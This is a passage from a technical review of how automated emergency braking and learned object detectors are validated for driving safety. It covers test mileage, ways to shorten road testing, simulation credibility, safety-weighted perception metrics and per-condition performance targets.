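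The calculation can go wrong if the detector makes most of its errors where they do the most harm. If it misreads overhead signs on busy highways, a vehicle may be close behind in three out of five cases of false braking instead of one in five. The car could then meet its limit for false braking and still injure three times as many people as the developers accepted.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that the method also ignores how uncertain each probability is. If all three are twice as high as the engineers assumed, the permitted rate of false braking is eight times too high. They also cite Putze and colleagues, who warned that a system that drives continuously affects these probabilities. For example, a car that often slows down early may have vehicles close behind it more often than a human-driven car would.

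### Fatal crashes and robotaxi mileage

The best-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the same stopping rule, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

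These figures were a strong argument against relying on test driving before release, but robotaxi companies have since driven distances on this scale while carrying passengers. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, about 31 million of them in the last three months of that period. At that pace it would pass 275 million miles around the end of 2026, and probably earlier if its fleet kept growing.

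Reaching that distance would not complete the test as Kalra and Paddock described it. Waymo has changed its software many times, and it drives mostly in a few cities, whereas the benchmark covers all US roads. Somebody also has to decide in advance whether to count a death in a crash that another driver caused. If one such death is counted, the required distance rises to 435 million miles. The evidence would also come only after the cars have carried the public for years, so it can't support the original decision to release them.

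Betschinske and colleagues say that for higher levels of automation, the AEB method requires test distances that no developer could drive. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that about the same amount of road testing as for current Level 2 systems "seems appropriate" for Level 3. That sounds more like a judgement about what companies can manage than a calculation.

### Ten ways to reduce road testing

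Betschinske and colleagues, who work at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reach the same confidence with less driving. Continental funded the study and would benefit from shorter tests, but the review is fairly critical. These are its ratings for validity (how well the method avoids errors that could mislead) and readiness (whether anything essential is missing):

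| Approach | Validity | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by exposure, control and severity | medium to good | good |
| Splitting the behaviour into trigger and response | medium to good | medium to good |
| Crediting redundant channels | medium | good |
| Lowering the required confidence | poor | good |
| Sequential testing | medium | good |
| Bayesian statistics | poor to good | poor to good |
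| Choosing routes with more hazards | poor | poor |
| Extreme value analysis | poor to good | medium |
| Reusing old recordings | medium | poor |
| Scenario-based testing | medium | medium |

Betschinske and colleagues call the ratings subjective. They found no approach that can fully replace field testing, and none that is both widely accepted and fully worked out.

**Trigger and response.** An AEB brakes falsely only after it predicts a collision that is not coming, and its decision logic rejects most of these predictions. If one false prediction in 1,000 leads to braking, a limit of one false braking per 10 million km allows one false prediction per 10,000 km. Developers can test that rate in about 37,000 km. They also have to show that the logic lets through no more than one false prediction in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 false predictions without any braking. They need 97.5% confidence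 in each of these two figures to have 95% confidence in the result. At one false prediction per 10,000 km, collecting 3,700 takes 37 million km, which is more than the original test.

Recordings from earlier vehicles could supply the 3,700 false predictions, but the developers would have to show that the new vehicle produces the same kinds of false prediction as the earlier ones. Betschinske and colleagues, who helped develop this method, list this as an open problem.

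The split works better for missed obstacles, because the trigger does not depend on the system. If obstacles that require emergency braking appear once every 100,000 km, and the developers accept one collision from a missed obstacle per 100 million km, the AEB can be allowed to miss at most one in 1,000. Traffic data can supply the rate at which obstacles appear, and about 3,700 trials on a test track could establish the miss rate, provided they resemble real encounters. Testing the collision rate directly would take 300 million km of driving.

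If a car brakes only when camera and radar agree, engineers can test each channel against a much easier target. For example, if the pair may produce one false alarm in 100 million encounters with harmless objects, two independent channels may each produce one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 encounters to test. But if even 1% of each channel's errors come from a shared cause, the pair produces about one false alarm in a million encounters, 100 times the limit. Statistical models can include this dependence only if the engineers know how large it is. A fully independent second AEB channel would usually cost too much, so this use of redundancy is mostly limited to parts of the function.

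In the sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, engineers repeatedly compare how well two hypotheses explain the data, and stop when one explains it much better. The hypotheses might be that the car has one event per 10 million km, which is the limit, or that it has half as many. If the engineers accept a 5% chance of passing a car at the limit and a 20% chance of failing one with half as many events, the car being tested passes after about 55 million km without an event, plus about 14 million km for each event that occurs. This is longer than the fixed test of 30 million km, but the engineers can continue after an event without starting again.

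The minimum distance is shorter than the fixed test's only if developers accept rejecting most cars that meet the stricter hypothesis. At 99% confidence, the chance of rejecting such a car would have to exceed about 92%. Betschinske and colleagues also criticise a test proposed in 2024 by Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri, which compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. This test needs less driving, but it no longer limits the chance of passing a system that is slightly too dangerous.

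In a Bayesian test, engineers start with a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about the event rate before the test, and update it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the required distance is the same 30 million km. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, it falls to 19 million km for the same car and evidence, because this prior gives more weight to rates near zero. Betschinske and colleagues therefore argue that choosing Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify driving less.

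A prior could also include results from an earlier model of the car, and ISO 21448 allows developers to use such results. This seems reasonable when little has changed, but there is no accepted method for deciding how much weight to give the old results when the software is new.

Hydrologists use extreme value theory to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record from the heights of smaller floods. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to near-collisions in driving data to estimate how often collisions occur. Their estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed much less driving than a test that counts only collisions. The results depended strongly on how they measured closeness to a collision.

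For false braking, engineers would measure how close the AEB came to intervening without cause. This assumes that false braking is the extreme end of a range of smaller errors. A learned detector may not behave that way. It could ignore a thousand signs completely and then report the next one as a car with high confidence, and the near-zero readings from the first thousand would not help engineers predict that error.

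**Routes and scenarios.** Developers could weight real driving as described above for simulations, by sending the fleet more often to roads with many confusing signs and giving each event there less weight. Betschinske and colleagues found no study showing how much driving this saves. They consider it safe to leave out conditions where the function is certain to be inactive, such as speeds above 80 km/h in ISO's example.

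In scenario-based testing, engineers list the situations in which a function operates, estimate how often each occurs per hour, and simulate the vehicle's response. They can then add up the expected number of hazardous events, as De Gelder and colleagues did in a case study. The accuracy of the total depends on how complete the list is, and Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for when a list is complete enough. Engineers also have to assume that the car behaves similarly between the values they test, for example at 42 metres if they tested 40 and 45. Studies have shown that this assumption sometimes fails, and it is especially doubtful for a neural network.

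### Credible simulation

Simulated kilometres cost little, and in 2019 ISO already allowed developers to agree on a split between simulated and real ones. It is hard, however, to show that a function behaves in the simulator as it would on the road. According to Betschinske and colleagues, current models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings are not accurate enough to replace road tests completely, and small errors in a model can change the outcome considerably.

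In November 2026, ISO published a specification for judging simulators themselves, ISO/PAS 34506. As Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports, it gives developers and authorities a common method for qualifying virtual test environments, at three levels:

- the performance of the simulation environment;
- the process by which its makers developed it;
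- the way in which testers use it.

The University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the project. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, not a full International Standard. Its title refers to automated driving systems, which do not include AEB, though an AEB developer could presumably use the same method.

The ISO method's main use will probably be in approvals under the new United Nations rules for automated driving. UN News reports that manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. Highways News says the ISO method can support that evidence but does not replace the regulation's requirements. It describes Regulation 185 as adopted, although the objection period in the United Nations notice had not yet ended.

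Comparing a simulator with reality is easiest for common errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian dummy in five of 100 runs on a test track and in one of 100 simulated runs of the same scene, the simulation may be too easy. Engineers cannot make this comparison for an error that occurs once in 10 million km, because they would first have to drive far enough to observe it. They have to assume that a simulator which reproduces the common errors also reproduces the rare ones.

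*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five approaches to assessing simulation models and finds that they rely largely on what the model's supplier reports, with few ways to check it independently. They also assess models one at a time, although a vehicle simulation connects many. A camera model and a fog model might each pass separately but produce unrealistic images of a foggy road when combined. The paper appeared in June, before ISO's specification, so its criticism does not apply directly to the new method. But a scheme that qualifies a whole simulation environment still needs a way to combine the evidence about its parts.

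### Testing again after a software change

Every result so far applies to the version of the car the engineers tested. In 2019, ISO described a typical history in which the average distance between unintended behaviours grows as developers fix problems, drops when they add a feature, and then grows again. ISO expected developers to decide before testing what would make them reset the distance counter.

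A strict developer would restart the test after every change, but that is hardly practical when the test takes years. A more lenient developer would need a reason to believe that a change is harmless. Engineers may be able to show this for a corrected warning symbol, but not easily for a retrained detector, because of the side effects described above.

Companies therefore commonly record sensor data during road tests and replay them through each new version of the software. If the sensors are the same and the engineers have validated the replay, they do not have to drive the distance again. Replay works well for testing false braking, because the recording contains all the sensor data the AEB would receive up to the moment it would brake. It works less well for a system that steers continuously, because a new version might have taken a different path, for which the recording has no sensor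 data.

Replay also loses much of its value when developers use the same data for training. Suppose an AEB system brakes falsely three times in 30 million km, and the developers retrain the detector on those three cases. If the new version produces no false braking on the same recording, this mainly shows that it has learned the three cases. To test it fairly, they need recordings they did not use for training. Even those become less independent each time the developers adjust the detector in response to the results.

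New hardware causes more trouble because a camera with a different resolution or position delivers different images, and even the vehicle's vibration can affect the measurements. Betschinske and colleagues found one company, the supplier ZF, that claimed in a 2021 press release to be able to convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded. They found no published details of the method and no scientific study validating such a conversion.

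## Measuring perception errors by their effect on safety

When engineers replay recordings through a new version of a detector, they can compare its output with human labels and count every mistake. Most of these mistakes would not change what the car does. To judge whether the new version is safer, the engineers have to give more weight to the few that would.

### Standard detection scores

A detector draws a box around each object it reports and gives the box a confidence value. Engineers compare this box, D, with the box G that a person has drawn around the real object. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

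IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the detected and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a detector places a 4.5-metre car one metre too far forward, the boxes share 3.5 metres of length and cover 5.5 metres, so the IoU is 0.64. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pascal VOC benchmark accepts a match at 0.5, while KITTI, a set of driving recordings, uses 0.7. The box in this example would therefore count as correct only under the Pascal VOC threshold.

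A reported box with a match is a true positive (TP), and one without is a false positive (FP). A real object that no box matches is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Both depend on the confidence below which engineers discard a box. If they lower this threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, define it as

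AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes of object.

The nuScenes benchmark has different rules, which *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains. A box matches an object if the distance between their centres is within a set limit, and engineers average the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Half of the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) comes from mAP. The other half depends on how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds.

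### Two detectors with equal scores

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h on a city street, with five other cars and five pedestrians in view. Detector A misses a parked car 80 metres away, in a car park 30 metres to the side of the road. Detector B misses a pedestrian who is stepping into the lane 25 metres ahead. Neither detector makes any other error.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
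| Precision | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AP for cars | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| AP for pedestrians | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| mAP | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With detector A, the car can stop in about 21 metres, assuming the same response time and braking as in the earlier example of a pedestrian behind parked vehicles. With detector B, it does not brake at all.

### Weighting by distance and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight between 0 and 1, which they calculate from positions and velocities. The part of the weight that depends on distance is

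w₁ = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

where d is the distance to the object and D is a limit that the engineers choose. They calculate w₂ in the same way from how close the object will pass if neither it nor the car changes speed or direction, and w₃ from the time until then. The combined weight is

w = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃)

Engineers then add up weights instead of counting objects. Safety-weighted recall is roughly the share of the total weight that the detector found.

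With limits of 50 metres for distance, 10 metres for the closest approach and 4 seconds for time, the pedestrian in the example has a weight of almost 1 and the parked car has a weight of 0. Detector B therefore scores much worse than detector A. But if the time limit is 10 seconds, the parked car's weight rises to 0.7, because the moving car will pass it in about five seconds. Under this formula, one high value is enough to give an object a high weight, even if the object is 30 metres from the road.

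The numerator of the recall formula uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed for the objects it finds. A detector that places other cars too close can therefore offset some of the recall it loses by missing a pedestrian, although its weighted precision falls.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared how well nine detectors found cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 metres, and in 1,425 with 4 metres. In one of these, the detector with the highest AP fell to third place. However, the top three were almost tied, with APs between 0.884 and 0.889 and weighted scores between 0.926 and 0.929, so many of the changes in rank probably make little difference to safety.

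### Counting objects the car could hit

Volk and colleagues first presented their metric in 2020. For each object that the detector misses, they check whether the car could collide with it. They predict how the car and the object will move during the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. The miss is critical if the predicted gap falls below the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for how far apart vehicles should stay. For a car braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s², the prediction covers 2.2 seconds. The car would reach the pedestrian in 1.8 seconds, so that miss is critical, but the parked car is too far away to matter.

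The basic score for detection is the average of two quantities. One is the mean IoU of the matched boxes, and the other is

1 − (misses + false detections) / real objects

Volk and colleagues scale this score down if the detector reports objects late or draws inaccurate boxes close to the car. They also multiply it by a severity factor, which depends on the speed of the hypothetical impact and whether the other road user has a crumple zone. The factor is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. In the street scene, detector A would score about 0.95, and detector B would score 0 if the impact counted as probably fatal.

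In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported nothing false, which gave it a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was zero. (Volk and colleagues had increased the speeds in the recording to create the collision course.) They also compared three image detectors on KITTI and on a simulated motorway:

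| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: mAP | Motorway: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On the motorway, RRC had the lowest mAP but the highest safety score, because it found the most objects that the car could have hit. It still found only 4% of all objects, and its score is in the lowest of the metric's five classes, "insufficient". On a simulated country road, it found 14% of the objects and scored 0.79, which counts as "very good". That scene contained only two objects, one of them too far away to matter, so it is a poor basis for the rating.

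The severity factors are a matter of judgement. Volk and colleagues set the two middle values by dividing the range into levels, and avoided stricter values because they would have lowered the score too quickly. A team that considered a serious injury almost as bad as a death could choose 0.1 instead of 0.5, which might change the ranking. *EPSM* (2025) describes a newer metric that uses real-world severity models and also covers lane detection, but warns that the metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

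*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lyssenko and colleagues apply a similar idea to pedestrian detection. They calculate the time to collision from all the positions that a pedestrian and the car could reach, instead of assuming that both keep the same speed and direction. This accounts for a pedestrian who suddenly starts to walk, but it also counts more objects as critical.

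### Covering the near side of an object

A detector can find an object and still put its box in a dangerous place. If the box around a truck ahead is one metre too far away, it doesn't cover the truck's rearmost metre, and the planner treats that space as free road. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore require that a box cover the whole object as seen from the car and be no farther away than the object.

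In a later version, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score each matched box as the product of two terms. The first is the share of the object's outline that the box covers in the car's view. The second is an average ratio of true to estimated distance for three visible points on the near side, with each ratio capped at 1. (The 2026 formula has a maximum where the cap requires a minimum, as in the 2022 version.)

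For a truck 10 metres long whose rear is 20 metres ahead, a box one metre too near and a box one metre too far both have an IoU of 0.82 when seen from above. The nearer box gets the full coverage score of 1. The farther box scores about 0.86 because it looks smaller, covering about 91% of the truck's outline, and its distance ratio is 20/21.

The score is less useful for assessing false braking, because a box that is too near can make an AEB system intervene unnecessarily. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could get a perfect score by placing every box directly in front of the car. They therefore combine coverage with standard accuracy scores. The 2026 version, NDS-USC, is the average of NDS and the mean coverage score.

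Coverage also applies only to matched boxes. The missed pedestrian in the street scene has no box, so the coverage score alone would be perfect for both detectors. Only the NDS half of NDS-USC reflects the miss, and it gives no extra weight to pedestrians in the car's path.

Liao and colleagues found that some detectors with good mAP and NDS, such as PGD and BEVFusion, did less well on coverage. They also tested a system that combines a vehicle's sensors with roadside sensors at an intersection. For this they used EC-IoU, a form of IoU in which each point of the labelled box has the weight

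(distance to the box's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 2, a point at the rear of the truck counts more than twice as much as one at its front. With ordinary IoU, the combined lidar system had an mAP of 67.5% and the vehicle's own lidar had 57.0%. Most of the combined system's advantage disappeared with EC-IoU, which gave 55.8% and 55.1%. The combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the vehicle.

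### Changes in the planned path

Engineers can also run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the results. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) trained a neural network as the planner, using about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. The network uses a map and the objects' bounding boxes from the previous two seconds to estimate how likely the car is to be in each 30-centimetre square at several times over the next four seconds.

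They compare the two forecasts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the forecast made with the real objects, and Q is the forecast made with the detected ones. The planning KL divergence (PKL) is the KL divergence between P and Q, summed over all the forecast times. It is zero for a perfect detector.

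For example, a simplified planner that chooses only between stopping and continuing might give stopping a probability of 95% when its input includes the pedestrian. If detector B misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 5%, and the divergence is 2.65. If detector A misses the parked car, the probability of stopping might change from 5% to 4%, and the divergence is only about 0.001.

Philion and colleagues used PKL to find the worst mistakes in a leading detector's output. The worst was a false detection directly ahead that made the truck in front appear to be reversing, so the planner expected the car to stop. Such a mistake could cause false braking. They also showed online workers pairs of detection results on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and asked which result was more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79% agreed with PKL. This supports PKL as a model of human intuition about danger,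 but some workers appeared to misunderstand the task, and the study did not measure collisions.

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the same detections can get different PKL scores with different planners, so engineers should compare scores only if they come from the same planner. A planner that has learned to ignore pedestrians at the roadside would make missing them look harmless. Philion and colleagues assume that other road users do not react to the car during the forecast. A large change of plan could also produce a high PKL without putting anyone at risk, for example if the car changes lanes for no reason on an empty road.

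A planner can also show where a missed object would matter before any miss occurs. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserts a hypothetical object at each location and checks whether the planned action changes. For a braking controller, the area where it changes is a corridor ahead of the car. This corridor shortens once the car is slowing down and disappears when the car is already braking as hard as it can. The method uses high resolution only for this area and for the detections that the current action depends on. On three sets of driving data, it led to the same braking action as full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The comparison is with another detector's output, so an object that both miss does not count as an error.

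### Errors that last

A planner can often ignore a false object that appears in a single frame, but one that stays may slow the car for a long time. Kaul and colleagues calculate how much braking each error would call for. For a false object at distance R, the required deceleration is

a = (v − u)² / (2 × (R − (v − u) × t))

where v is the car's speed, u is the false object's speed and t is the reaction time. They average this over the frames that call for braking and multiply it by the duration of the error. The result, called False Speed Reduction, is the total speed the car would lose. In one nuScenes recording, a false object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking it called for was gentle, but the total came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

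For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues take the highest deceleration that it required of the vehicle at any moment. With their assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian in the street scene initially requires 4.6 m/s². If the detector misses the pedestrian for half a second, the required deceleration rises to 6.9 m/s². After one second it is 13.9 m/s², above the 10 m/s² that they treat as the physical limit.

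These results are in physical units, which makes them easier to use in a SOTIF argument than a score between 0 and 1. Engineers could count how many errors per 1,000 km would require braking above 5 m/s², for example, and compare that rate with a performance target. A safety score of 0.79 cannot be converted into a rate of false braking. Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds, so engineers could examine the rest first.

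For AEB, however, emphasizing duration can be misleading. A false object that would require braking at 6 m/s² for half a second adds up to only 3 m/s, less than half the total for the 19-second error. But it could trigger an emergency stop, while the longer error might never activate the AEB. ISO's 2019 example counted any unnecessary braking longer than 340 milliseconds.

Recorded data can also understate the danger of a missed object. In one example, a detector failed to match a vehicle ahead for about 16 seconds, and the highest deceleration required was only 2.4 m/s². But the recorded car slowed down with the vehicle in front. A car that relied on this detector might have kept its speed and needed to brake much harder. Kaul and colleagues say their metrics are for finding and sorting errors and do not replace tests in which the detector's output affects the driving.

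### Errors in the labels

All these metrics depend on the labels being correct, which Liao and colleagues state as an assumption. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, by Hoss and colleagues, treats reference data as a separate problem alongside metrics and scenarios. Patel and Jung show a KITTI frame in which a box counted as wrong may contain a real object that nobody labelled. If one real car in 500 has no label, a perfect detector will appear to make about two false detections for every 1,000 correct ones. Engineers could not use such data to verify a limit of one false detection in 10,000.

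The nuScenes rules also leave out some real objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* notes that labelled objects count only if the lidar or radar received at least one echo from them. Failing to detect a pedestrian hidden from both sensors behind parked vehicles would therefore not count as a miss, even if part of the person is visible to a camera.

### Evidence from driving tests

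A better score should mean fewer collisions, but few studies have tested this. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, did so in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each at two stages of training. They then connected these 16 detectors in turn to the same planner, which drove 36 city routes of about 1.5 km. The table shows how strongly each offline score correlated with the results, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

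| Score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the last planned position | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-centric measures predicted collisions less well than plain AP, possibly because they average over every frame, so many harmless changes can obscure a few dangerous ones. Distance-weighted AP, which counts closer objects more, correlated most strongly with collisions, at 0.955. It correlated less strongly with the overall driving score, which also depends on how much of the route the car completes.

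These results are a reason not to rely on planner-centric measures alone, but Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, and they used only one planner and 16 detectors. If the detectors are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with collisions is about 0.74 to 0.97 for AP and 0.44 to 0.92 for average path change. The real difference between the correlations could therefore be small.

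Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier simulations. The correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS-USC. The coverage score alone had a correlation of 0.814, hardly more than NDS, so the improvement came from combining the two. This is encouraging, but the researchers who designed the metric also ran the test.

When SparseDrive, a network that handles both perception and planning, was trained with EC-IoU, its collision rate on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its NDS also dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer who looked only at NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. However, the reduction is small, about two frames per training run if the rate refers to the 6,019 frames of the validation set. The test also used recorded traffic, in which other vehicles could not react to the planned path.

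*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares planners' scores on recorded data with their results in a simulator, where their decisions affect what happens next. For the eight planners with complete data, the overall score on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in the simulator. The collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be chance with so few planners. The simulator also penalizes driving too slowly, so a cautious planner can avoid collisions and still get a poor result.

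## Evidence for a learned detector under each triggering condition

A detection score describes a detector's results on one set of recordings. For a SOTIF argument, developers also need a limit the detector must meet, and evidence that it does so in rain, at long range and under the other triggering conditions in the ODD.

### From a vehicle-level criterion to a detector target

ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" for a limit on one element of the system, but Patel and Jung note that it does not define the term. Engineers can derive such a target by working backwards from a limit for the whole vehicle. Suppose they accept one false braking per 10 million km, and the car passes ten harmless objects per km. The AEB may then brake for one harmless object in 100 million. If the planner brakes for only one wrong detection in 1,000, the detector may be wrong about one object in 100,000.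 If radar must also confirm each detection, and confirms one wrong detection in 100, the detector's target becomes one in 1,000.

The detector's target is now 100,000 times less strict than the vehicle's, and all of that difference comes from assumptions about the planner and the radar. The assumption about fusion is especially doubtful. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks with different data, architectures and starting weights to classify small images, and the networks' errors still had a correlation of almost 0.6. With that correlation, two networks that each misclassify 1% of images would both be wrong on about 0.6% of them, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation but did not remove it. A camera and a radar may be more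 independent than these networks.

A detector's supplier often does not know which vehicle the detector will go into. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, the supplier can then develop it as an "element out of context". The supplier documents its assumptions about the vehicle and the permitted rate of each insufficiency, and the vehicle manufacturer must check them for the complete vehicle.

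The target also depends on how errors are related over time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The learned component is allowed to fail with a probability of 2 in 10,000, and it confirms a sign if enough of 12 images show it. If six images were enough and misses were independent, the detector could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet that limit. If it instead recognised each sign in all 12 images or in none, it could miss the sign in only 0.02% of images.

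### Adding up the conditions

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, treat the permitted crash probability as a risk budget and divide it among hazardous scenarios. Within each scenario, they calculate the probability of a hazardous misperception M from the conditions that affect perception:

P(M) = Σ P(cⱼ) × P(M | cⱼ)

P(cⱼ) is how often condition j occurs in the scenario, and P(M | cⱼ) is the misperception rate under that condition. The conditions must not overlap, and a "nominal" condition covers everything that the others leave out. This invented example has three:

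| Condition | Share of encounters | Wrong detections per million encounters | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Darkness without heavy rain | 8% | 50 | 4 |
| Heavy rain | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |

The detector makes a total of 53 wrong detections per million encounters, three-quarters of them in heavy rain. Halving the error rate in heavy rain would reduce the total by 38%, compared with 8% for halving it in clear daylight. In a region with twice as much heavy rain and an equal reduction in clear daylight, the same detector would make 93 wrong detections per million encounters.

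In a case study, Salay and colleagues applied the formula to a lidar detector in a car approaching a stationary one at 40 km/h. The moving car's tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, another five frames without braking make a collision unavoidable, so a hazardous misperception requires at least 14 missed frames out of the 55 in the approach.

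| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes, upper bound | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with a 99% confidence margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Contribution per million approaches | 11 | 89 |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk, although the detector missed the car slightly less often in them. Their share is large because there are only 67 frames of crowded scenes, which leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. Testing more of these scenes could reduce the calculated risk without any change to the detector.

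If a vehicle approaches an intersection every 500 metres, the result corresponds to one collision every 5,000 km. The rate is this high partly because Salay and colleagues pessimistically assumed a stationary car at every intersection and a crash after any 14 misses. They also assumed, optimistically, that misses in separate frames are independent, but concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If the detector detected each car in all frames or in none, the chance of losing one in an ordinary scene would be 6.7% instead of 1 in 87,000.

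An average over all conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a camera detector that found 65% of 24,650 labelled people overall, and also 65% on clear days. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. Even with so few people, the 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 45%, well below the average. However, the interval treats each person as an independent trial, and several of the 22 may have been in the same image.

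Separate limits can also avoid unnecessary restrictions. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a learned driving planner with sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was too strict for four of six scenarios.

### Using a threshold in another condition

Developers can reduce the share of wrong detections by rejecting detections with high uncertainty before they reach the planner. They choose the rejection threshold using recorded data, which may come mostly from clear weather. Patel and Jung tested whether such a threshold still meets its target when the condition changes. They report that ISO 21448's example of a statistical argument assumes one environment and does not cover others.

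They used ensembles of four PointPillars networks, which detect cars in lidar data, and kept a detection only if at least three networks found the car. They measured each detection's uncertainty with two indicators. The spatial indicator is one minus the average IoU between the networks' boxes, so it rises when the networks disagree about a car's position or size. The existence indicator is one minus the networks' average confidence, counting a network that missed the car as zero. If three networks report a car with confidence 0.9 and the fourth misses it, this indicator is 1 − 2.7/4, or about 0.33.

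The performance target limited the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames. Patel and Jung set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance. They also used exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, which do not count as performance targets.

They selected each threshold with a method called Learn then Test. It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it step by step until a statistical test can no longer show that the share of wrong detections is within the limit. The last threshold that passes meets the limit with at least 95% probability, provided that the data are independent and the condition stays the same. Patel and Jung then used the threshold unchanged in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The intervals in this table are invented examples for a 1% limit:

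| Outcome | Interval | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 0.2% to 0.8% | Developers can use the threshold there if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | 1.5% to 4% | They choose a new threshold, restrict the function, or add a measure in tracking, fusion or planning |
| Not determined | 0.5% to 3% | They record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

The study compared near and far distances in both KITTI and nuScenes, clear weather and rain in nuScenes, and the two datasets with each other. Patel and Jung included the comparison between datasets as a control. It changed the detector as well as the sensor and location, because each dataset had its own trained detector.

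### Results counted in frames

Patel and Jung first treated every frame as independent and repeated the analysis with five random splits of the data. This gave 240 outcomes, of which 168 were "applicable" or "not applicable". They could not select any threshold at 0.1% or 0.01%.

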